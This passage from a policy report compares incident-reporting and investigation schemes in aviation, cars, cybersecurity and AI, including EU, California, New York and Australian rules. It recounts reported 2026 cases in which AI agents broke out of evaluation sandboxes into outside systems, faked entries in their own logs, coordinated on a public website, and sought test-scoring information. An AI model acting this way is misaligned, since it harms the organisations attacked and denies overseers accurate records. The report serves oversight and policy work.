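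Better sharing might still have helped. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know that their aircraft had set off alarms on airliners, because the FAA had no process for telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter, publish a database of them, and notify everyone involved while the relevant records still exist. ASRS-style anonymity would make those notifications harder. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing sign without naming anyone, but it may be unable to tell an operator what its helicopter did without identifying the flight.

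### What would carry over to AI

Removing names works for ASRS because it receives around 100,000 reports a year from a very large workforce. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even an average can reveal too much about individual companies. Suppose three developers learn that they average 10 incidents per million test runs. A developer whose own figure is 4 can work out that its two rivals average 13. If a fourth then joins and the average rises to 12, everyone can calculate that the newcomer's figure is 18, assuming the other figures haven't changed.

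An AI body could avoid much of this by sharing information about hazards instead of rates. After the Irregular incidents, for example, it could have passed on a warning about the test machines without saying who had found the fault. PARTS shows that a small group of competitors can pool data, but its carmakers contributed equipment records, and a record of a developer losing control of an agent would be much more embarrassing.

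Employees could also report individually, as pilots do. There are many more engineers at developers and evaluators than there are companies, so it would be harder to guess who had filed a report. But an engineer may worry more about losing their job than about a fine, and a regulator's promise like the FAA's wouldn't stop an employer from firing them. An AI scheme would therefore also need protection against retaliation by employers.

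Legal protection for AI companies would also have to differ from what the FAA offered pilots. The FAA's waiver was valuable because the agency controlled pilots' licences. The United States has no federal AI regulator with comparable power over developers, and much of their legal risk comes from private lawsuits and state law. Protection modelled on the Patient Safety Act would therefore be more useful to them than a waiver from one agency.

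The FAA's conditions would also be awkward for a company. A pilot with a violation in the past five years loses the waiver. That is reasonable for one person, but a developer runs many models and millions of tests, so one finding against it could remove protection from every team. Near misses would fit the scheme more easily, but the exclusion for accidents and crimes would leave a developer unsure whether it could safely report the July break-ins, since unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime.

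The ten-day deadline would be worth copying, especially the part that counts from when a person should have become aware of the problem. If the deadline ran only from actual discovery, a developer could keep its protection indefinitely by not searching its logs. Counting from when the developer should have known would give it a reason to search them regularly.

Most AI evidence is machine-generated logs, so the flight data in ASIAS is a more useful precedent than the reports in ASRS. Logs capture events that no engineer noticed, but they may contain customers' data, passwords and commercial secrets. A model's reasoning and tools can also reveal which company made it, even with the company's name removed. MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's May workshop recognised the conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information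 in them.

A neutral body might avoid collecting all the logs by writing a search for a particular kind of event, such as a model contacting an outside address during a supposedly offline test. Each developer would run the search on its own records and return a count and a few edited examples. An outside auditor could repeat some of the searches to check the answers. Developers would first have to record the same basic facts, which many hospitals failed to do. The Washington crash shows that someone would also have to read the results and be able to act on them, since software flagged 874 encounters there and the reviewers still missed the pattern.

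ASRS publishes edited reports, but an AI body would have to restrict some technical details to the developers affected. Destroying the original reports, as NASA does, would protect reporters and leave less for an attacker to steal, but it would also stop investigators from going back to a log when a later incident made it important. Leaving the originals with each developer would avoid creating one large target, but the body would need developers to promise to preserve them.

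### What exists for AI

No neutral body for AI appears to combine confidential reports, removal of identities, pooled analysis and legal protection. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest among developers, but its members are the companies that share the information. The October practices direct voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA, but the NSA also decides which models the June executive order covers. Public databases are independent of developers, but Wei and Heim point out that these databases lack industry support and often lack the detail needed to prevent similar incidents.

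After an Athens roundtable on serious AI incidents, The Future Society (2026), a policy non-profit, reported that lessons from other sectors had not been applied systematically and that it was hard to give companies an incentive to disclose incidents. In slides for NIST's workshop, the AI Incident Database suggested starting with governments, which are large users of AI and so have their own reasons to collect data on accidents and malfunctions. They could pool reports of failures from their own agencies before persuading any developer to take part.

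In June 2026 members of the US House of Representatives introduced H.R. 9333, which would define terms such as "vulnerability", "failure" and "safety incident" and create a route to federal incident reporting. McGregor welcomed the bill's voluntary starting point but expected difficult political negotiations over definitions and thresholds. He is also working with Arcadia Impact on how companies can use incident data without increasing their liability.

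NIST plans to set up an incident-management "community of interest", in which organisations would discuss new problems, exchange lessons and help shape guidance. It could hold workshops and incident-response exercises. More than 400 people attended the May workshop, so there is plenty of interest. NIST also plans to form a smaller group on monitoring and containing highly capable agents, and to work on what AI logs should record. These efforts could produce the common formats that a pooling body would need. But the published plan doesn't mention anyone receiving confidential incident reports, removing names from them or offering legal protection, and it sets no deadlines.

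## Reporting incidents to public authorities

Developers can ignore a voluntary scheme, so several governments have made some incident reports compulsory. The EU and California already require them, New York will from January 2027, and Australia proposed a similar duty in November 2026. The EU and California rules were both in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI notified the EU, but California concluded that its law did not require a report.

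### What the laws require

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Australian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In use; the EU has had power to fine developers since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Announced on 10 November 2026, with no draft law |
| **Who reports** | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia |
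| **To whom** | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The Australian Government |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Rapidly" |
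| **Internal use** | Disputed | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Undecided |
| **Near misses** | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | No, apart from some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Undecided |
| **Penalties** | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | "Significant" |
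| **What the authority must pass on** | No duty to warn other developers | A report to the Governor and Legislature | A yearly report | Not specified |

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code of practice, developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Future of Life Institute adds that signatories must send updates every four weeks, file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep their records for at least five years. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but must still follow the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes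 the fines and the AI Office's power to test models itself.

California requires much less detail than the EU code. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report there must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved a frontier model. Reports under the EU code should also include the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. Another developer could use that information to look for the same fault in its own systems, if it had access to the report.

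California's statute requires all frontier developers to report incidents, as LexBlog says, although Davis Wright Tremaine mentions only large ones. The penalties that O'Melveny describes apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one could break the rule without risking a fine.

Large developers in California must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Officials could learn from them about models that the public can't use, but the summaries cover possible harms and don't have to include incidents that have already happened.

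None of the three existing regimes requires the authority to warn other developers about a fault. In California, incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, but Cal OES may share them with the federal government and other state agencies, and it must report to the Legislature and the Governor. In Europe, the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that most of the work is done once a developer has written a report, so leaving it with an agency that can't act on it wastes most of the benefit.

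### The US federal channel

At the federal level, developers can report incidents but don't have to. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA contain ten recommendations, and the last three cover reporting. According to National Law Review, a developer or evaluator should take these steps after an incident:

1. Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding.
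2. Make any reports that existing law requires, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA.
3. Voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA further information about the incident or near miss, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.
4. Publish information where appropriate.

The practices also recommend keeping the model's weights, its reasoning and the actions that safeguards blocked. Records of blocked actions would be useful for documenting near misses. ExecutiveGov traces the practices to the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which asked NIST to add AI to existing incident response plans. The practices have been available since 16 October, but there are no public figures on how many reports CAISSI or the NSA has received.

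The White House's Super Intelligence Force plans to set up a reporting process but has no legal power to demand reports, though one October headline described the process as a mandate. The Force doesn't appear to have published a form or a deadline. Until it does, a developer can't tell whether a report to CAISSI will also satisfy the Force.

Two bills in Congress would put more of this into law, but neither has passed. H.R. 9333 covers incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act covers embedded evaluators, who might find incidents that a developer missed. If Congress or a federal agency created a reporting rule at least as strict as California's, Cal OES could recognise it, and developers could then follow the federal rule instead.

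### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was responsible. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, in more than 17,000 actions over a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

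OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity by its agents as early as May.

On 23 July, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI but declined to describe it, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before disclosing their incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, the Commission learned of OpenAI's role about a day before the public did. That was well within the code's five-day limit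 for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, because the limit runs from when a developer learns that its model was involved.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later added that California never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena explain why the threshold is so hard to meet. Three of the four categories in California's definition, which New York and Illinois share, require actual harm, and nobody reported any here. That leaves the category on deceiving the developer, which has three tests:

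- **Deception.** The model must have used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls. In July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **No test designed to elicit it.** Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably passed this test, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking inside a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. KQED takes the stricter view that the law excludes this kind of evaluation altogether.
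- **Greater catastrophic risk.** The event must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. This is probably the hardest of the three to prove from a break-in that injured no one and did limited financial damage.

Two weeks after Snow's testimony, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it harder to argue that the agents did not deceive OpenAI, though the evidence on catastrophic risk is still disputable. More generally, a developer may need to finish an investigation before it can tell whether California requires a report, but the state needs that report to decide whether to investigate.

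California also accepts reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have told Cal OES about the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. But a victim can't supply the developer's logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the state attorney general has since announced an investigation, and that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, after opposing an earlier and stricter California bill.

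### What the EU heard about later incidents

The EU's broader rules produced a report on the Hugging Face incident, but it is less clear whether they did so for other OpenAI incidents. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used a German website for software developers as a message board. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman had refused to say when the report arrived. OpenAI may have sent it only after the researchers published their findings, or he may have been referring to a different report.

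Euractiv also found that OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, in which researchers accused its agents of looking for security flaws in RubyGems, an online software library. OpenAI said that its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it couldn't confirm the accusation. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

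The AI Office can request information from developers without waiting for an incident report. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can fine a developer for a misleading answer and run its own tests on the model if the answer is inadequate.

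The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about their incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the request public on 14 October. According to Stegmüller's summary of that article in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the office thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient but had not found a breach of the Act, and there was disagreement over whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model, so a rule limited to released models would not cover much of what happened.

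### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The intrusion became known in August, and the government received notice in September. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

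At least a month passed between the intrusion and its discovery. None of the deadlines in the table would have shortened that delay, because they start only when a developer learns of an incident. They could have shortened the time between discovery and notice. Even if the discovery came on 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September and a 15-day deadline on 15 September. But a developer would have sent those reports to officials in New York, Sacramento or Brussels, and none of those regimes clearly requires the officials to tell the Australian government. The incident probably fell outside the American definitions anyway, since the public account mentions neither an injury nor deception of OpenAI.

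A review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted on 10 November. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, on AI systems that behave in unintended ways and on cyber incidents caused by agents. Recommendation 4 concerns legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. The review also recommended that the government explore support for reporting near misses and consider changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

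The government announced its plan for new AI legislation the same day. Besides reporting incidents, companies would have to secure their models at every stage of development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

Piper Alderman points out that, in its announcement, the government didn't define a frontier AI company or a notifiable incident, or say whether directors could face penalties. For a case like the Medicare portal, the definition of an incident matters more than the size of the fine. If the definition covers only harm to patients or theft of personal data, an agent could enter a statistics portal again without triggering a duty to report.

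### GovAI's seven recommendations

The Hugging Face case led GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, to propose changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, even though reporting laws were already in force. It makes seven recommendations:

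1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

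The second recommendation would have removed any doubt about whether the Hugging Face test counted. Better attribution would also have helped, since Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. The last recommendation does the most to connect institutions, because without it a second developer might never hear about the fault, even if all the others worked.

The main objection to the first two recommendations is that regulators would receive too many reports. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope events in a single evaluation, and a developer runs far more tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the scope of each reporting duty to the work it creates, so that many kinds of event require a short notice and only a few require a detailed report. California could apply this to near misses by asking large developers to include the number of near misses in the summaries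 they already send every three months. A sudden rise in that number would give officials a reason to ask for details.

Reporting also takes up staff time, often while the same people are trying to stop an attack. Arnold and Llerena would let a developer send a simple notice first and the full account once it has resolved the incident, much as the EU code does. The developer would still face different forms from different governments. If it lost control of an agent in January 2027, it could have to report to New York within three days, the EU within five and California within fifteen. A shared form would help, provided each authority could still ask its own follow-up questions.

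Companies also object that compulsory reporting could force them to incriminate themselves. American companies, unlike their individual employees, have no constitutional right to refuse on that ground, but the worry is still reasonable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, it would likely have violated US computer crime law. An honest report of such an event could therefore attract prosecutors' attention.

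The Commission's reporting template says that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. Australia's existing "limited use" rules go further by restricting how the government can use certain voluntary disclosures in enforcement. A parliamentary committee recommended extending them for frontier AI companies, but the November announcement didn't mention this. Kolt and colleagues proposed combining protection from liability with a deposit that developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back gradually by taking part in good faith.

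### What crash reports reveal about automated cars

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has dealt with many of these problems since June 2021. Its Standing General Order requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the result was serious enough, such as a death or an airbag going off. They must also report some less serious crashes involving automated driving systems.

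A company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash before reporting it. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever, for example, an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system. The Hugging Face break-in would plainly have required a report under such a rule, without anyone having to determine whether the agents were deceptive.

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392, or about 70%. It had a large number of these cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers relied heavily on customers to tell them about crashes and so probably missed more. Tesla's share therefore doesn't show that its system was the most dangerous.

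The data also leave out how far the cars drove. If one company has 100 crashes in 100 million miles and another has 20 in 10 million, the second has twice the crash rate despite the lower count. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Anthropic's July disclosure gave both figures, which work out to one incident per 47,002 runs. Even then, a regulator would need to know how dangerous the tests were, because runs can differ in risk just as motorway miles differ from city-centre miles.

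Some crashes appear more than once because several companies can report the same event. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, and Tesla has withheld its descriptions of crashes and the software versions involved. Outsiders can therefore count Tesla's reports but often can't tell what happened or whether an update fixed the problem.

The order has changed three times. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. It also stopped requiring reports on driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because the car was towed, and on automated-driving crashes with damage of $1,000 or less. This supports the concern about over-reporting, but it shows that a regulator can start with a broad rule and narrow it once it knows which reports are useful. The drawback is that a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new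 rule rather than safer cars.

Compulsory reports can also be late or incomplete. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. NHTSA could pursue both companies because crashes leave evidence with police, hospitals and witnesses. If an AI agent broke into a system and the target didn't notice, a regulator would have less evidence to check a report against.

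The reports have been most useful for finding patterns that need investigation. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the driverless-car company Waymo, partly because of reports that its cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars. NHTSA could already demand further information and order a recall, and it could change its reporting rules without waiting for Congress. Arnold and Llerena want AI regulators to have similar power to revise what developers report and to investigate afterwards. In California, by contrast, widening the definition of a reportable incident would take a new law.

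## Standing commissions that investigate incidents

In some industries, a standing commission investigates why a reported accident happened. It is a permanent body with its own staff, and it can recommend changes but can't punish anyone. These industries use a commission rather than a regulator because the regulator's own decisions may be part of the cause, and because a company that expects a fine has reason to say little.

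### How the NTSB works

The NTSB started in 1967 as part of the US Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, because an investigator inside the department could hardly criticise the department's own agencies, which include the FAA. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. An investigation of a major airline accident goes roughly like this:

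1. Investigators take charge of the wreckage and flight recorders. The NTSB can inspect company records and issue subpoenas for documents and witnesses.
2. The NTSB names as "parties" the organisations whose technical knowledge it needs, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. The FAA always takes part. No party can send a lawyer or an insurer to represent it.
3. Experts from the parties join NTSB staff in groups that collect the facts. Each party can later submit its own view of the cause.
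4. NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties, and the members vote on the probable cause and the recommendations.
5. Staff record how each recipient answers a recommendation and judge whether the answer is acceptable. The Transportation Department has 90 days to reply.

The NTSB needs the parties because nobody understands an aircraft as well as the company that built it. But the parties also have a conflict of interest, since lawsuits usually follow a crash and each party would prefer that someone else be at fault. Researchers at RAND, whom the NTSB had asked to study the system, warned about this conflict in the late 1990s. Having several parties helps, because an airline will probably object if a manufacturer leaves out something important.

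Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though plaintiffs can still use the facts its investigators collected. This rule doesn't protect employees from retaliation by their boss, so some may still be unwilling to talk. In AVweb's *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy says that many FAA employees were afraid to speak to investigators after the 2025 Washington collision.

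The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations, but it has long said that recipients accept about 80% of them. That rate counts every recommendation equally, so a new checklist item counts as much as new equipment on every aircraft. Since 2008 the NTSB has recommended equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, and regulators still don't require it. According to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026), the NTSB published a side-by-side comparison of the 50 recommendations it made after the collision and a House bill presented as addressing them, and told two committees that it couldn't support the bill.

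The House later passed an aviation safety bill by 396 votes to 10, but the two chambers still hadn't agreed on a final text in late July, according to Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (2026). Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports that Homendy has said she would support a law that makes the collision recommendations compulsory. Without such a law, the NTSB relies mainly on public embarrassment to get its recommendations followed.

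### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In February 2022 the US government set up a weaker version of the NTSB for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board had up to 20 members, whom the director of CISA appointed, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*. They were government officials and volunteers from private organisations, and the board had no power to compel evidence. It completed three reviews:

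- **Log4j (2022):** a flaw in a free software component that companies use all over the internet.
- **Lapsus$ (2023):** a hacking group that broke into large companies with simple methods.
- **Microsoft Exchange Online (2024):** a Chinese operation that stole tens of thousands of emails, many from senior US officials.

The Microsoft review had the clearest effect. The board found that the company could have prevented the intrusion, and criticised its security culture. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, says that Microsoft's chief executive responded by telling all staff to put security ahead of other priorities. The company also tied part of its executives' pay to security. Greene helped create the board and later served on it, so he has reason to think well of it. Microsoft had also announced a security programme before the report came out.

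The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct the public record, and an internal investigation would have had no outsider to ask them. In September 2023 Microsoft published a theory of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. It later found no evidence for the theory, but didn't correct its statement until March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it.

Conflicts of interest were a constant problem for the CSRB. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* names members from the security company SentinelOne and from Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud computing. Greene writes that members often had to withdraw from reviews, and that the board couldn't easily add temporary voting members to replace them. An AI board would probably find conflicts harder to manage, since many of the people who understand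 frontier models have worked for a developer.

Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but Greene expects another company might refuse. He would give the board a limited power to demand evidence, perhaps with approval from outside officials. He thinks the board would rarely have to use this power, because companies would know it existed.

Greene describes the board's dependence on CISA as perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. In late 2024 the board began to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications companies. CISA was helping victims respond at the same time, and some companies worried that it would share what they told it with the board. He spent weeks assuring them that it wouldn't. They were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the NSA, although both also had seats on the board. An investigator can therefore reduce information sharing if companies think that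 what they say when they ask for help will be used as evidence.

The Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, before they had finished the Salt Typhoon review, but kept the executive order that created the board. Unlike the NTSB, the board was not established by law, so a single memo was enough to remove its members. Four Democratic senators asked for the board's return in May 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Greene wrote that September that the government had appointed no new members, and there is no public sign that it has done so since.

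### The inquiry at OpenAI

AI has no standing commission to investigate incidents. The closest equivalent so far is a pair of reports on the Hugging Face break-in, both published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, and investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, wrote the other.

According to OpenAI (2026), its board-level Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's own review. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and invited METR and Redwood to examine how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that examination, which the two sides agreed on 29 July.

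The three investigators could address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. Their terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

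METR took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, then invited the team back twice. The table shows how much depended on those extra visits.

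| Visit | Records available | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then about 200 more; the full record of the agents' main message board arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in total | The agents' reasoning was clearer, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
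| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total, most of them chosen by a simple search | The team had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and learned that agents had faked some entries in their own transcripts |

If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the public might not have learned about the faked entries, which are relevant to whether California's law required a report.

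OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases marked in the text. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

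Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about this, because an airline can't decline the next investigation. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader praised the investigators but argued that nobody should call work done on these terms independent. Another thought the investigation was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

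### What the two reports settled

The reports agree that an internal research model drove most of the attack. OpenAI also repeated the team's check for missing transcripts with a larger sample and confirmed that most of the activity was missing at that stage. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators depended on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their work informed its own analysis.

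The outside team changed the public understanding of the agents' motives. Arnold and Llerena, like many others in July, had written that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, but the team hadn't had time to check that classification carefully.

Some of the most important institutional findings come only from OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then paused some evaluations, made repairs and approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The NTSB would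 want to know who approved the restart and what they had been told, but the outside team's terms didn't cover these questions.

OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Other developers may need this finding most, because their training could have the same flaw, but the outside team couldn't examine it. The team also didn't assess the changes OpenAI promised, which CyberScoop says include alerting staff within 30 minutes of a problem and automatically pausing work if nobody resolves it. OpenAI chose these changes itself, and no outside body is responsible for tracking whether it makes them.

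Problems with the evidence left other questions open. By 19 July the agents had enough access to OpenAI's systems that they could feasibly have altered the message records, which OpenAI copied the next day. The team thought tampering was unlikely but couldn't rule it out. It also had too much material to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The team caught the model making errors and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

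### Proposals for a permanent investigator

People have proposed an "AI NTSB" for years. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an "AI NTSB"?* (2023) suggested that the AI Incident Database might fill that role instead, but a database can only collect what others have already found. The 2026 incidents led to more specific plans.

Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act would create a five-member board with no regulatory role. The board could issue subpoenas, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint its members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The bill would give the new board the legal power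 that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked and make it harder to abolish.

The bill covers major cybersecurity incidents, particularly those that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but a model giving dangerous medical advice or helping someone make a weapon probably wouldn't, so the board would investigate only some kinds of AI incidents. In November, members of both parties proposed another cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*), but neither board exists yet.

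METR proposes that developers track incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, which wouldn't require a new government body. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, METR's team could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the main model. The team's terms also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for this work, but its experience at OpenAI shows why the access matters.

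Any permanent investigator would face several practical difficulties.

**Preserving evidence.** While repairing its systems on 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software that the agents had used to communicate. The repair was sensible, but it destroyed evidence by erasing the agents' earlier messages. After a plane crash, the operator has to preserve the wreckage and the recorders. An AI rule could similarly require developers to copy the logs before making repairs and to keep the exact version of the model. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a House bill that would require developers to preserve forensic records. But the duty can start only when someone realises that an incident has happened, so developers would also need to keep routine logs long enough for incidents to be noticed.

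**Reproducing the event.** A model can act differently each time it runs. Anthropic found about one break-in per 47,000 test runs in July. At that rate, an investigator would need about 141,000 more runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one more. Changing one condition at a time and measuring a more common warning sign would often be more practical. For example, OpenAI's team believed that impossible tasks had encouraged agents to cheat, so someone with access to the model could remove those tasks and count how often agents still tried to cheat. These experiments would need secure computers, since the investigator would be trying to provoke the same dangerous behaviour.

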